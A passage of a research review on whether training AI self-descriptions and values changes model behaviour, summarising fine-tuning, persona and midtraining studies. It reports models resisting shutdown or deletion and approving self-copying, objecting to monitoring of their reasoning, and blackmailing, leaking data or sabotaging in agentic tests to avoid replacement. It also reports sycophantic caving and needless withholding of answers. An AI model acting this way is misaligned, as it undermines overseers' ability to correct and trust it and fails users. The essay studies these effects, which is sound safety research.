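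| Goal | Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Compared with the untrained models, rejection rose by 18 points for weights, 32 for the running process and 43 for the family. It stayed the same for goals and fell by 6 points for preferences. The increases Hao and Ho report (45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 points) are much closer to the gaps between the last two columns, so they seem to be differences between each group of models and models trained on other answers.

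The comparison is still useful because the models had the same kind of training and only its content differed. Most of this training made models more willing to approve changes. For instance, models that learned to identify with their family rejected the deletion of their weights only 5% of the time. Identifying with something seems to have protected against this fall in resistance when that thing was threatened, and in three of the five cases to have raised resistance above its original level.

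The untrained models are also hard to compare against because they almost always refused to have their preferences replaced, which left little room for an increase. Before training, one of the five models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, declined to decide in most cases, so its rate of rejecting a new goal is based on nine answers. Excluding gpt-oss, the rate of rejecting a new goal rose by about 16 points.

The training did not generally make models more protective of everything about themselves. On average, four of the five groups rejected fewer changes to things they did not identify with than the untrained models did, but the group that identified with the running process rejected about 12 points more.

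### Why a model might accept its own shutdown

The models trained to identify with their weights are the best test of whether a model applies a new self-description or only repeats it. They learned that the model is its exact set of weights, that anything with those weights is the same model wherever it runs, and that it ends only when no copy exists. The dialogues never spelled out what follows from this, such as that deleting every copy would end the model but shutting down one copy while another survives would not.

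Hao and Ho tested this with a proposal to shut down the current system, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute. When the substitute was an identical copy in another location, the weights-trained models approved 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the untrained models. When the substitute was an unrelated system, the weights-trained models approved 18% of the time, compared with 58% for the untrained models. The weights-trained models also described an identical copy as "me" in 70% of answers, which the untrained models almost never did.

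A general reluctance to be shut down would have lowered approval in both cases. The models that identified with their running process are a good contrast, because that process ends no matter what replaces the model. They approved replacement by an identical copy 11% of the time and by an unrelated system 5% of the time.

The evidence is stronger for the refusals than for the acceptances. If we leave out gpt-oss, which again mostly declined to decide before training, approval of the identical substitute rose only from 59% to 70%, and it fell in two of the four remaining models. Approval of the unrelated substitute fell from 73% to 10%, with a large drop in all four.

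The training never stated that ending is bad, and a model could learn exactly when it would end without treating that as something to avoid, so something else must also have contributed. The idea that ending is bad probably came from earlier training, since pretraining text is full of speakers who would rather continue to exist.

Self-descriptions also affected choices about copying. Models that identified with something that can exist in many places, such as weights or a goal, approved a redundant copy of themselves 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% for untrained models. However, they also approved copying an unrelated system 16% to 29% of the time, up from zero, so part of the effect was a general tolerance of copying.

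In another scenario, models chose how to configure a more capable successor. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train it as their continuation 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 4% for untrained models. Hao and Ho describe this choice as going against the operator's instruction, but their scenario lets the model choose the configuration.

All of these results are choices the models made in described scenarios, without access to their weights or to any real system. Hao and Ho point out that approving a proposal to replicate is not the same as trying to replicate. They also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

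### Training a model to claim consciousness

A new self-description can also give a model preferences that seem largely unrelated to it. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short answers in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings. It still described itself as an AI. They then tested the model for 20 preferences that the training had not covered.

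The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It objected to people monitoring its reasoning, wanted more autonomy and lasting memory, and said it deserved moral consideration. It showed no clear change in its attitude to having a physical body or to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests, like most in the study, measured stated preferences.

As a control, the researchers trained one model to say that it was running on a toaster, and it did not differ significantly from the original. They trained another to deny being conscious, using the same short answer format. These controls make it unlikely that training on any strange claim, or on any short answers, would have the same effect. A model trained to claim that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one trained to claim that it was a conscious AI, which counts against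 the idea that the training just made GPT-4.1 imitate people.

When the researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, the models' preferences shifted in the same directions but less far. One could also object that the training answers did not sound like anything GPT-4.1 would write, so one of the researchers repeated the training with answers GPT-4.1 had generated itself. The shifts were larger, and he suspected this was because the new answers were longer and contained more about consciousness and emotion.

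A few tests come closer to measuring action. In one, a simulated user asked GPT-4.1, which had been trained to claim consciousness, to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems. It sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring, but the user had invited its views and it did not try to hide them. Chua and colleagues found that models acted on their new preferences only when explicitly prompted. They saw no sabotage, and the models kept helping with tasks that the models said conflicted with their preferences.

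One commenter on the online summary noted that DeepSeek showed almost no effect in most of the tests about safety research. Even in GPT-4.1, the new self-description had a much clearer influence on what the model said than on what it did unprompted.

To find out where the preferences came from, another commenter asked the original GPT-4.1 how good or bad each of the 20 things would be for "conscious AI" in general. Its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the results for the conscious-claiming model. This was a single quick run, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 had already learned views about how people should treat a conscious AI, and that the training only taught it to claim to be one. The weights-trained models may have worked the same way. In both cases, a short statement about what the model is could have changed which of its existing views it applied to itself.

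Researchers can also make a model claim consciousness by altering its internal activity instead of training it. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that this shifted answers to 95 questions about values, feelings, religion, hope and freedom. But these answers were again stated preferences. Removing a direction in the model's activity associated with safety shifted the answers about values just as much, so the change in those answers may not depend on claiming consciousness.

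*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) is more relevant to the chatbot that caves, because it measures how models respond to pressure. Its training texts emphasised autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation. Several measures of standing firm, including sycophancy and accuracy when a user disagreed, did not change together, and the pattern differed between models. A developer therefore can't assume that a chatbot that describes itself as more independent will be less sycophantic.

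### Training a model on the reactions of someone who feels incapable

The best evidence that a self-description can affect actions comes from an experiment based on Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive therapy. In this theory, the core beliefs that cause automatic thoughts also shape what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the theory to predict how far the effects of narrow training would spread.

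The training data covered six core beliefs in opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, a language model wrote about 343 immediate reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Someone who believes they are incapable might react with "I should have planned for this. I never manage to." These reactions served as the training replies, and they almost never named the belief.

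The researchers trained ten open models on one belief at a time and gave them a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply a model was most likely to produce as its choice. They focused on five kinds of response that they had not trained the models to give: statements about oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

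Before training, models chose each belief about one time in six on average. Afterwards they chose the trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time, an increase of 14 to 24 points depending on the model. The shift appeared in all ten models and all five kinds of response. Most questionnaire items measure stated preference, which here includes how a model describes itself. The coping items are closer to choices in a described scenario, and answers to them shifted less. Across the ten models, the average increase was about 25 points for statements about oneself and 14 for coping.

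Wu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

- Fine-tuning of any kind might have caused the shift. But models trained on emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not reproduce it. They did become more likely to choose "worthy", though the models trained on that belief chose it more often still.
- Models might have become more negative or positive in general. In that case, the three beliefs on the trained side should have gained equally. Instead, the trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the choices on its side, where an equal split would give it 33%. The exception was "unlovable", because training on it raised choices of "worthless" even more.
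- Models might have matched the wording of the training text. But even the third of items where the correct reply had the smallest advantage in similarity shifted by 15 points.
- Models might have picked up the belief from a few sentences that gave it away. But the less revealing half of the sentences spread to the other kinds of response in about the same proportion.

### "I don't know"

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the beliefs affected tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. They gave five sets of models 817 multiple-choice questions, with and without an "I don't know" option. Three sets came from separate training runs of one Llama model, one from Qwen and one from Gemma.

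When "I don't know" was not an option, the models trained as "incapable" got about as many questions right as those trained as "capable". When it was added, the incapable models gave it a probability of 10% to 20% on the questions that both had answered correctly, compared with 3% to 4% for the capable models. The incapable models were therefore 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to withhold an answer they could give.

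This is close to an action, because a model that won't answer a question it can answer has become less useful. However, the researchers measured the probability of an option without having the models write anything. They also compared the incapable models with the capable ones, not with the originals, so the ratio doesn't show whether one group became more hesitant or the other less so.

The prediction about needs also held in all five sets. When choosing replies in described scenarios, models trained as "worthless" were 7 to 15 points less likely than those trained as "worthy" to pick ones that stated a need of their own. The evidence for several other predictions was weaker. Models trained on any of the negative beliefs were less confident and worse at social reasoning, so these effects did not depend on the particular belief. Training a model as "unlovable" had no clear effect on behaviour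 specific to that belief.

The effect of a self-description on sycophancy, the caving chatbot's problem, varied by model. Versions of Llama trained to describe themselves as incapable were 11 to 47 percentage points more likely to change an answer after pushback than versions trained to describe themselves as capable. Qwen and Gemma showed no difference.

### Personas that change only the self-report

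Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found almost the opposite of Wu and colleagues. They described a persona (the character whose words a model produces) in the prompts of 12 models and measured the models' self-reports and behaviour. One persona was agreeable, and the other was high in self-regulation, or control over one's impulses.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers gave each model a moral dilemma, then presented it again with a user's conflicting opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Changing the answer is an action. To test for risk-taking, they described a game in which each card could bring a gain or a loss, and asked how many of 32 cards the model would turn over. This is closer to a choice in a described scenario. In people, agreeableness tends to go with giving in to others, and self-regulation with taking fewer risks.

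The researchers measured the effect of each persona by how well a model's answers revealed that it was there. They used logistic regression, in which a coefficient *β* means that an increase of one standard deviation in a score multiplies the odds of the persona being present by *e* to the power of *β*:

change in odds = *e*^*β*

In the paper's main example, *β* was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, which multiplies the odds by about 52. For sycophancy it was 0.03, which raises the odds by only about 3%. Across three ways of writing the persona, the sycophancy coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one was statistically significant. The largest would raise the odds by about 38%. None of the risk-taking coefficients was significant.

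An agreeable persona therefore had a very large effect on what models said about themselves and little or none on whether they gave in.

### Why do the results differ?

Sorting the main outcomes by grade shows that the disagreement isn't simply between words and deeds.

| Study | Stated preference | Choice in a described scenario | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and Ho | Models called an identical copy "me" | Models protected what they identified with | Not tested |
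| Chua and colleagues | Broad shift | Few results reported | Edits when invited, no sabotage |
| Wu and colleagues | Clear shift | Fewer stated needs | More "I don't know" |
| Han and colleagues | Very large shift | Little change in risk-taking | Little change in sycophancy |

The most obvious difference is that Han and colleagues used prompts, whereas the other studies trained their models, but prompts can also have large effects. When Chua and colleagues instructed the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences changed much more than they did after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues gave four models a belief in the prompt and repeated four of their behavioural tasks. The prompts reproduced the effect of training in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

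Both failures were in Qwen3-8B. Training it to describe itself as incapable rather than capable had raised the probability of "I don't know" by about 16 percentage points, but no prompt raised it by more than about 2. So training sometimes changes behaviour that a prompt barely affects, though this can't explain why personas had so little effect across 12 models.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Hao and Ho used only described scenarios, and asked about exactly the thing each model had learned to identify with. Even so, scenario choices can differ from self-descriptions. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with their choices in concrete scenarios designed to measure the same traits, and finds an average gap of 22.7 percentage points. Models often described themselves as more impulsive when upset than their choices suggested. A new self-description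 that changes a model's questionnaire answers might therefore change its scenario choices much less, and its actions even less.

The breadth of the traits probably matters more. Agreeableness, for example, predicts particular behaviours only weakly, even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in 11 models by also asking about specific intentions, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across three tasks. The correlation for broad traits was no higher than 0.07.

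But for sycophancy, the link depended on the model's earlier answers still being in the conversation. When the researchers moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Most of the link remained for honesty, which they measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Adding personas made the self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link in any model that had lost it. Broad traits therefore explain some of the gap, but not why personas failed to change behaviour. Contreras also found a gap with a questionnaire about chatbots' own habits, so the use of human traits can't be the whole explanation.

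Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, made the same change to a model's internal activity while it filled in a questionnaire and while it played gambling games. Changes based on descriptions of a risk-taking person affected self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. Changes based on the model's own choices in the games affected behaviour in all 16 tests but affected self-reports only weakly.

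Instructions about the task itself, such as to turn over as many cards as possible, affected both. But only about a third of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed cues about quantity and other surface features. A model that turns over more cards because it was told to turn over "as many as possible" is following an instruction and has not necessarily become more willing to take risks.

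These results suggest that a self-description changes behaviour more easily when the two are close in meaning. "I am incapable" leads fairly directly to "I don't know", and "I am my weights" to "don't delete my weights". "I am agreeable" is less directly connected to a different verdict on a moral dilemma. Shared wording can't fully explain the results, though. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in four of the training replies for "incapable" and five of those for "worthless", but the effect was larger for "incapable" in every set.

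Wu and colleagues also compared opposite beliefs, which should show a larger effect than Han and colleagues' comparison of one persona with a model's usual manner. Most chatbots already describe themselves as agreeable, so a persona may not have made their behaviour much more agreeable. Han and colleagues also combined 12 models in one analysis. If a persona affected sycophancy in only a few of them, as the belief of being incapable did in Wu and colleagues' Llama model, the effect could be missed in the combined figure.

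A fairer test would be to train the same models on agreeable and disagreeable reactions, separately describe the same characters in a prompt, and measure sycophancy in both cases. If training changed sycophancy and the prompt did not, the difference in method would explain much of the disagreement. If neither did, that would suggest that models can describe themselves as agreeable without acting that way.

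### Could rehearsing a flaw make it worse?

Suppose the developer of the chatbot that caves when users object wants it to recognise this weakness. She writes several hundred training examples in which it describes its reaction to an objection: "He sounds so sure. I must have got it wrong again." These closely resemble the examples that Wu and colleagues used to make models act as if they were incapable, so the chatbot might learn to believe that it is often wrong and cave more often.

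She might hope to avoid this by presenting the examples as material for reflection. In cognitive therapy, patients often keep a thought record, in which they write down a situation and the thought it provoked so that they can examine the thought. Wu and colleagues tried this format. They also presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts and as examples on a therapy worksheet. These are the increases in how often each model chose the trained belief on the untrained parts of the questionnaire:

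| How the sentences appeared in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points | 19.2 points | 18.9 points |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 points | 15.6 points | 15.4 points |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 points | 12.8 points | 11.9 points |
| Examples on a worksheet | 11.2 points | 11.6 points | 11.6 points |

The thought record weakened the effect, but almost two-thirds of it remained. Attributing the thoughts to someone else reduced it less, although the models' judgements of that person then changed more than their judgements of themselves. So the risk extends to sentences without the word "I" and to exercises labelled therapeutic. Wu and colleagues compared these formats only on the questionnaire, so it isn't clear how much of the effect on "I don't know" would remain.

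The comparison with therapy is incomplete because writing the thought down is only the first step for a patient. If the woman who avoids conflict writes "I can't cope when he raises his voice", her therapist will ask about times when she did cope. The researchers trained the models on the thought in every format but never on a reply that questioned it. They also did not test how the trained models would respond to a long conversation or to evidence against the belief.

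A plain report of a flaw may be less risky than a rehearsed reaction. "I give in to about 40% of objections" describes a habit without expressing the attitude that might lie behind it. Turpin and colleagues trained models to admit taking shortcuts, and those models took shortcuts only slightly more often at first. Li and colleagues trained models to admit errors, and those models did not clearly misbehave more. But these experiments used different models and different flaws, so they can't show that the form of the admission made the difference.

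The developer could find out by training four copies of her chatbot. The first would learn the plain report, and the second the first-person reactions. The third would learn the same reactions, each followed by a check of the facts and a decision to keep the correct answer. The fourth would learn neutral replies of the same length. She would then have users dispute correct answers and count how often each copy, and the original, gave in. If the copy trained on reactions alone gave in more often than both the original and the copy trained on neutral replies, rehearsing the flaw would have made it worse. The copy that also learned to check the facts would show whether a better response can cancel that effect, although any improvement might come from practising the response rather than from the self-description.

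## Does teaching a model its values and the reasons for them change what it does?

Teaching a model its intended values and the reasons for them can make it behave much better in staged tests, especially when developers also show it examples of good behaviour. It is less clear that the reasons cause the improvement. Most of the training texts also describe an AI behaving well, so the model may be learning from that example instead. In independent tests, a small amount of contrary training undid much of the effect, even though the model in one of them still endorsed what it had first been taught.

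### Why examples alone can teach the wrong lesson

Developers usually teach values through demonstrations, which are sample conversations where the model behaves as they want. But the same demonstrations can fit several values. Researchers at Google DeepMind had this problem in 2026 when they tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. They wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was vague. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

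Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, try to prevent such mistakes by explaining the values first. A developer starts with a spec, a document that sets out how the model should behave and why. The developer then trains the model on a large and varied set of machine-written documents that discuss the spec, and only afterwards on the demonstrations. The researchers hope the model will treat each demonstration as an example of a value it has already learned.

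In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, to a love of affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a love of American culture. They then gave both copies identical demonstrations of these preferences. When asked about subjects the demonstrations hadn't mentioned, the affordability copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the American copy endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

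These are stated preferences, the weakest grade of evidence. The researchers also supplied the reasons, so this is closer to suggestion than to insight.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment with six models and checked a simpler explanation. Documents that praise American culture might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it later learns about cheese. If the documents change what the model learns from the demonstrations, the two together should do more than the sum of their separate effects:

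interaction = score with both − score with demonstrations only − score with documents only + score with neither

Suppose a model takes the pro-American side 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 42% after the cheese demonstrations alone and 50% after the documents alone. If the two effects add up, both together should give 52%, and the interaction is zero. If both together give 65%, the interaction is 65 − 52 = 13 points.

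Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve tests, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. Llama had an interaction of 16 points for American values but none for affordability. The cheese effect therefore seems real but small, and it depends on the model. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so their estimates are rough.

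### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also used agentic misalignment tests, in which the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the emails that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The company is invented, but the model has to use the email tools itself, so the test is closer to real action than picking an option from a list.

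The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each demonstration was a single question and answer, so the demonstrations looked very different from the test. Baines and colleagues later re-tested the original team's released models.

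| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, re-tested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents had a very large effect on Qwen2.5 and a much smaller one on Qwen3. For Qwen3, demonstrations alone accounted for 40 points of the 47-point fall, and in the re-test adding the documents removed only about three more points. In both models, documents alone had a much smaller effect than documents and demonstrations together.

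Training on the documents could partly replace written reasoning in the demonstrations. Models trained on the documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning misbehaved less than models trained only on demonstrations with reasoning.

The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations a model needed. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that models trained on the documents could match the others with 10 to 60 times fewer. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did as well without the documents as with them, and both versions scored near zero for misbehaviour. The documents may therefore be a quick way to teach something that many good examples would also teach. A harder test would be needed to tell, because this one can't separate two models that almost never misbehave.

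In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers said that the models in this experiment already had chat training when the team trained them on the documents. The team wanted to know whether the method works on finished products. In the cheese experiment, the model was trained on the documents before it had learned to be an assistant.

### Do reasons work better than rules?

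The same team compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also gave the values and motives behind each one, and the third split each rule into many narrower ones until it was as long as the second. The amount of training was the same for all three.

Both additions reduced misalignment, so more detail helped whether or not it consisted of reasons. But the explanations worked better against one kind of bad reasoning, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* gives the example of a model arguing that its own deletion is an irreversible action, which a rule is supposed to prevent. For Qwen2.5, this kind of reasoning appeared in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were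 6%, 2% and zero.

A plausible interpretation is that a model is less likely to accept an argument that defeats a rule's purpose if it has learned what that purpose is. However, Li and colleagues' evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced the decision.

The Decoder also reports that the training documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value. It wasn't enough for both to appear in the same training data. This resembles the definition of insight that Grosse Holtforth and colleagues use, in which a person has to make a new connection.

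### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published the most direct comparison of training a model on good conduct with and without the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the misconduct.

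This had surprisingly little effect, so the researchers generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more fully, and the researchers removed the instruction before training on them.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misalignment rate afterwards |
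|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Staged dilemmas, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Staged dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More staged dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because the researchers found similar results after cutting each dataset in the comparison to 8,000 conversations.

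The reasoning may not be the only difference, though. In one published example, an AI faces replacement because of an unfair performance measure and could falsify the data. In the response written under the added instruction, the AI refuses and also plans to record the problem openly and object through the proper channels. Training on such responses teaches a model why it shouldn't cheat and what it can do instead.

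In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, for instance because breaking a rule or evading oversight would help them reach a reasonable goal. Claude advises them and never has to resist a temptation of its own. Yet training on this data reduced misconduct as much as training on staged dilemmas did, and the staged dilemmas took 28 times as many tokens. It is as if the woman who avoids conflict began to disagree with her husband after some weeks of advising her friends about their marriages.

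The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer under an instruction to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Claude then compared the draft with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Rewriting could have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both, so this result doesn't show which of them Claude learned from.

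Claude trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Training on the staged dilemmas did not improve results on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a real example of the same problem. Anthropic trained it on staged dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

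### Reciting values without acting on them

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The best mixture cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. (These models had received only light chat training, and the figures cover blackmail alone, so they aren't comparable with the 22% above.)

Some of the stories draw on ideas about human mental health. In about 12,000 of them, an AI character sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and the narrator describes what is going on in its mind. Few of these situations resemble blackmail. Adding the stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the comparison. The researchers don't know whether the psychological skills mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would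 have worked.

The researchers worried that a model might memorise the constitution without being influenced by it, so they compared many experimental models. Those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content.

This evidence has the same weakness as the correlation between insight and improvement in patients. The models had trained on different amounts of text. A model that trained on more would probably remember the constitution better, but it would also have read more descriptions of an AI behaving well. Those descriptions could reduce blackmail even if recall had no effect. Good recall also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In the same research, reinforcement learning improved models' recall of the constitution but not their scores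 on the open-ended questions. At Google DeepMind, early models could list the traits they had been taught but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

Models also answered differently when researchers asked "what do you think" rather than "what does Claude think", which is another sign of incomplete learning. The difference remained after training on high-quality answers, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models don't fully identify with the Claude persona. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when a test scenario gave the AI another name. A model can apparently learn what Claude values as a fact about a character without holding those values itself, much as a patient can learn her therapist's theory of her without believing it.

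Baines and colleagues found an even clearer gap between stated values and behaviour. They invented a shipping business in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter. The charter's rules cover which crews qualify and whose turn it is, but not cost. They then showed the model 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

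When the researchers made the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model trained on unrelated documents. They then repeated the training after changing 164 of the demonstrations (2%) so that the clerk went against the charter and took the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Without the charter documents the figure was 5%, so the documents still had a small effect.

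The two versions of the model trained on the charter knew its rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. A developer who only talked to them would have had little reason to suspect that one usually ignored the charter. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The patient who told De Smet and colleagues that he or she knew "rationally" what to do was in a similar position, although the model may have forgotten some of the rules.

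However, the documents gave the clerks little reason to follow the charter except that it was their job, so this experiment is a better test of whether a model acts on rules it has learned than of whether it acts on values it understands. Baines and colleagues ran a closer test of the second question by returning to the documents about shutdown and impermanence, which do give reasons. They replaced some of the good demonstrations for Qwen2.5 with bad ones. When 2% were bad, the model misbehaved 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% were bad, it misbehaved 67% of the time even with the documents, as often as before any of this training. So the documents helped protect the model against a few bad demonstrations, but not against many.

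### Texts about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it learned about AI in pretraining. They suspected that stories and articles about dangerous machines might lead a model to expect an AI to misbehave, and then to misbehave itself. They trained small models from scratch and varied only the text about AI.

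The ordinary model chose the misaligned option in 45% of test questions. Adding documents about AIs that behaved well under temptation, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered the rate to 9%. Removing most of the text about AI instead lowered it to 31%, and adding documents about AIs that behaved badly raised it to 51%. The good examples still helped after later chat and safety training. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% with them and 34% without them.

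Each test question describes a situation and offers two options. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it serve the developers' goals or secretly make it serve the AI's own. The test therefore measures which option the model predicts an AI assistant would choose. It can't show whether the model would act that way itself, and the researchers acknowledge that their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

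The documents also closely resembled the test questions. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well. They wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks. The rate on these fell from 40% to 6%, so the models hadn't just memorised answers. But these questions had the same two-option format and covered similar dangers.

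OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to extend the result to a larger model similar to the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive training in reasoning but no safety training.

On the original two-option questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than before. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on bad examples did better in a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.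 In tests where the model acted as an agent, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

If stories about bad AIs help as much as stories about good ones, the model can't be learning mainly from good examples or good reasons. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may simply make right and wrong more prominent for the model. The experiment was preliminary and used only one set of documents, and the blackmail result leaves open the possibility that better texts would do more.

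### Reasons or examples?

Nearly all the texts that improved behaviour show an AI doing the right thing and also explain why, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed. The documents Tice and colleagues used describe what the AI chose and why it rejected the alternative. Anthropic's stories narrate the decision and the thinking behind it. Freud's "working through" raises the same difficulty, because it combines insight with practice.

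Baines and colleagues partly separated the two by replacing the worked examples in the charter documents with general descriptions. A small Gemma model followed the charter 65% of the time after training on the usual documents, 37% after training on the versions with only general descriptions, and 22% after training on unrelated text. Worked examples therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. The descriptions still said that clerks followed the charter, so even the remaining third may not come from understanding.

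The models also often failed to apply rules they had only read about. The researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven deciding rules and tested the models on the other two. In this test, the documents included examples of all seven. They raised use of the two undemonstrated rules from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the larger Gemma model.

In a second setting, researchers trained three models on documents about an imaginary programming language, then showed the models examples of four of the eight rules being tested. The models began to use those four much more, but their use of the other four fell from 39–49% to 8–26%. Practising part of what a model has been taught can apparently weaken the rest. In a version with reinforcement learning, use of the four rules left out of the examples rose during training, but only to about 20%.

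Google DeepMind's results also favour examples over documents. Chat demonstrations improved Gemini's behaviour on all four safety tests, which differed from the training. Documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the demonstrations, but the team spent weeks getting them to work. The effects of training on conduct can also spread widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well beyond the areas they had trained.

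The best evidence that teaching a model reasons changes what it does comes from Anthropic's advice data, because the data contains no example of an AI resisting the temptations in the test. A model that imitated the data would have learned only to give good advice. But advising a user not to evade oversight still implies that evading oversight is wrong, and a model could apply that judgement to itself without using the reasons.

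The developer of the chatbot that caves could test this more directly with four sets of documents of equal length:

- Reasons only. The documents explain why people most need a correct answer when they are sure of a wrong one. They never describe a chatbot.
- Conduct only. They describe chatbots that stand by correct answers, with no explanation.
- Both. The chatbots stand by correct answers for the reasons given.
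- Neither. The documents are about something else.

A separate copy of the chatbot would train on each set, and then all four would train on the same demonstrations about disputed facts. The test would be a case the demonstrations don't cover, such as a user who wants praise for a bad business plan. If the copy whose set gave only the reasons flattered this user less than the copy whose set was about something else, the reasons would have changed its behaviour without an example to imitate. If only the copies whose sets described other chatbots improved, those chatbots' example would be the more likely cause.

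She could add a fifth set with a poor reason, such as that standing firm keeps conversations short. The cheese experiment suggests that a model may apply whatever reason it is given to new situations. A copy trained on this set might keep its answers about facts correct but praise the business plan at once, because that would end the conversation sooner. So a reason might affect a model even if it isn't the true or best one, but a bad reason could make the model behave badly in new situations.

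### What the training may not prevent

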